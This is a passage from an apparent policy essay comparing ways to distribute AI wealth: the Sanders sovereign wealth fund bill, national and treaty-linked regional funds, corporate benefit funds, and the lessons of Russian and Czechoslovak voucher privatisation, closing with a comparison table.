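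Senator Bernie Sanders' office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5 per cent of the fund each year would give every American more than $1,000. The bill does not guarantee this payment, because Congress would have to approve the money each year and could spend it on housing or health care instead. Americans would have no firmer claim to the payment than Alaskans have to their state's Permanent Fund dividend.

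Finding the cash would also be difficult. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) raises the question of how the fund could pay 5 per cent when it may not sell shares. The bill provides only that payouts shall not require a sale, which is narrower than a ban on selling, but the problem remains. If the companies paid dividends worth 1 per cent of their market value, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $200 for each American. The fund could use its votes to demand higher dividends, but the companies would then have less to invest.

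Seven commissioners would control those votes. The president would choose them from lists supplied by the leaders of the Senate and the House of Representatives, and no more than four could belong to the same party. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, whose legal protection against removal had the same wording.

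The commissioners would also send representatives to every company's board, to promote goals such as worker welfare and public safety even when shareholders would lose money. The American Action Forum, a conservative think tank, objects that representatives with the same agenda at every company could coordinate the whole industry. The bill forbids such coordination and requires the commission to publish its votes every quarter. These are useful checks, but seven people with half the votes in every large AI company would have more control over the technology than any single executive has today.

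A government that owns AI shares also has a reason to keep their price high. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) makes this point about a 2 per cent stake in a $3 trillion company, which would be worth $60 billion. If the Sanders fund held $7 trillion of shares, a safety law that cut their price by a tenth would cost the fund $700 billion.

The bill is unlikely to become law soon. Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* reports that it went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. It will lapse when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control Congress, but McQue's *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (2026) notes that Trump can veto whatever they pass. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) says that companies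 or their shareholders might also challenge the law as unconstitutional. A smaller scheme has better prospects, because Trump has said he might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What national funds leave to everyone else

The bill's opening findings describe AI as the product of humanity's collective knowledge and call for the wealth it produces to benefit humanity, but the payments would go only to people in the United States. Foreign shareholders would help fund them. For example, a Japanese pension fund that owned 1 per cent of an affected company would be left with 0.5 per cent.

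Other countries can set up their own funds, and some have. Universal Asset Owners reports that Canada started one in April with C$25 billion, though it is for energy, minerals and infrastructure. Poor countries cannot afford funds large enough to be useful. To pay each of Bangladesh's roughly 175 million people $1,000 a year from a 5 per cent payout, a fund would need $3.5 trillion, about seven times the country's annual output.

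The United States could also share some of its payout. If it gave the rest of the world a tenth of the $350 billion that Sanders hopes for, each person would get about $4. If the money went only to the 800 million poorest people, each would get more than $40. That would help them, but they would depend on a yearly decision by a Congress they cannot vote for.

AI companies could give money abroad directly. Anthropic has said it will put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund if its shareholders agree, and that the fund might pay "specific populations". Its board could add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rose by half above a baseline. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reports that Anthropic was worth close to $1 trillion earlier this year. At that value, 5 per cent would be about $50 billion, or $6 per person worldwide. AI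 companies have not settled who will choose the beneficiaries. Elon Musk urged Anthropic to give the shares directly to the public, and promised one SpaceX share to every child in America.

### Regional funds joined by treaty

Several funds could share the work of a global body. Suppose a treaty created eight, each with its own managers and custodian, and let people move their accounts between them. Competition would make threats less effective. In the earlier example, a person valued free speech at $500, and an official's threat meant a 20 per cent chance of losing $10,000 a year for speaking out. If another fund would pay the same person $9,000, speaking out would cost only $200 on average, which is less than $500, so the threat would fail.

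If each regional fund relied on AI companies in its own region, North America's would be rich and Africa's would have almost nothing. A treaty could give the funds a fair start by dividing an initial stock of shares among them by population. If those shares were worth $12 trillion, a fund for Africa would receive about $2.3 trillion and would not have to ask North America for money every year. But persuading the United States to hand over the shares would be about as hard as persuading it to join a single global body.

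Competition between the funds could also fade. The funds would have to compare their registers to stop people from claiming twice, and the office that did this could grow into the central body the treaty was meant to avoid. Authoritarian governments might also forbid their citizens to switch funds.

Public funds are already quite concentrated. La Región's *Los fondos soberanos y la inteligencia artificial, socios a largo plazo* (2026) reports PwC's finding that the ten largest sovereign and pension funds hold 41 per cent of all such funds' assets. In 2025 almost half of the money that such funds invested went to the United States. Eight funds that all owned the same American companies would protect people against a bad manager, but not against a crash in AI shares or a hostile American government.

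### Voucher privatisation in Russia and Czechoslovakia

Giving assets straight to the public avoids a permanent distributor, but the new owners may not keep them. From October 1992, Russia offered every citizen a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. People could exchange it for shares, hand it to an investment fund or sell it for cash. Nearly 150 million people received one. Vouchers sold for about $4 to $20, so even at the top price they were worth only about $3 billion in total.

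Many Russians sold quickly because inflation was destroying their savings. Others trusted funds that later disappeared. Most firms also let their managers and workers buy a majority of the shares cheaply, and by the mid-1990s these insiders owned around two thirds of a typical privatised firm. Managers then bought many of the workers' shares.

Yelizarova traces the rise of the oligarchs to the cheap sale of vouchers, but many of the most valuable companies changed hands in a way that a better voucher scheme would not have prevented. In 1995 the government borrowed from a few banks and pledged shares in oil and metal companies as security. It did not repay the loans, and the banks ran auctions in which they or their associates often won the shares. The group around one bank, Menatep, obtained 78 per cent of the oil company Yukos for about $310 million. Less than two years later, Yukos had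 a market value of about $6 billion.

Czechoslovakia started its own scheme slightly earlier in 1992. An adult could buy a book of 1,000 points for about a week's pay and use them to bid for shares in nearly 1,500 companies. The law barred people from selling the points for cash. About 8.5 million people took part, many of them after Harvard Capital, a fund company unconnected to Harvard University, promised to pay back ten times the price of the book.

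Czechs and Slovaks gave about 70 per cent of their voucher points to investment funds. Banks that the state still partly owned ran many of the largest funds, so institutions close to the government regained much of the control. Some fund managers sold companies' assets cheaply to their own firms, which Czechs call "tunnelling". The Czech Republic had no securities commission until 1998. Viktor Kožený, who founded the fund company Harvard Capital, moved to the Bahamas, and a Czech court later convicted him of fraud in his absence.

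The Czech scheme still went better than Russia's. Yelizarova credits public education and a steadier economy, and the ban on selling points probably helped too. None of these stopped the people who managed the shares from stealing, and giving AI shares to billions of inexperienced owners would carry the same risk. A low-fee default fund that held every AI company in proportion to its size, and could not trade with its managers' own firms, would give managers fewer chances to steal.

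### The arrangements compared

The ratings below are rough judgements. They assume that each arrangement works as its supporters intend, except where the table states otherwise.

| Arrangement | Global coverage | Feasibility | Monitoring needed | Concentration of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single global body | Everyone, if the richest states join | Low | A world register, plus records of those who pay | High, even with safeguards |
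| Predistribution | Potentially wide, but uneven | High for training and local schemes, low for large transfers of shares | Little for training, more for shares | Low, if people keep what they receive |
| Open Global Investment | Anyone with savings and access to a stock market | High, since it is close to present practice | Company accounts and ordinary checks on investors | Moderate with several companies, very high with one |
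| National funds | Mostly people in rich countries or countries with AI companies | Moderate for small stakes, low for Sanders's 50 per cent | National population records and company accounts | High within each country |
| Regional funds joined by treaty | Everyone, if each fund starts with a fair share | Low | Regional registers and checks for double claims | Moderate, unless the funds collude |
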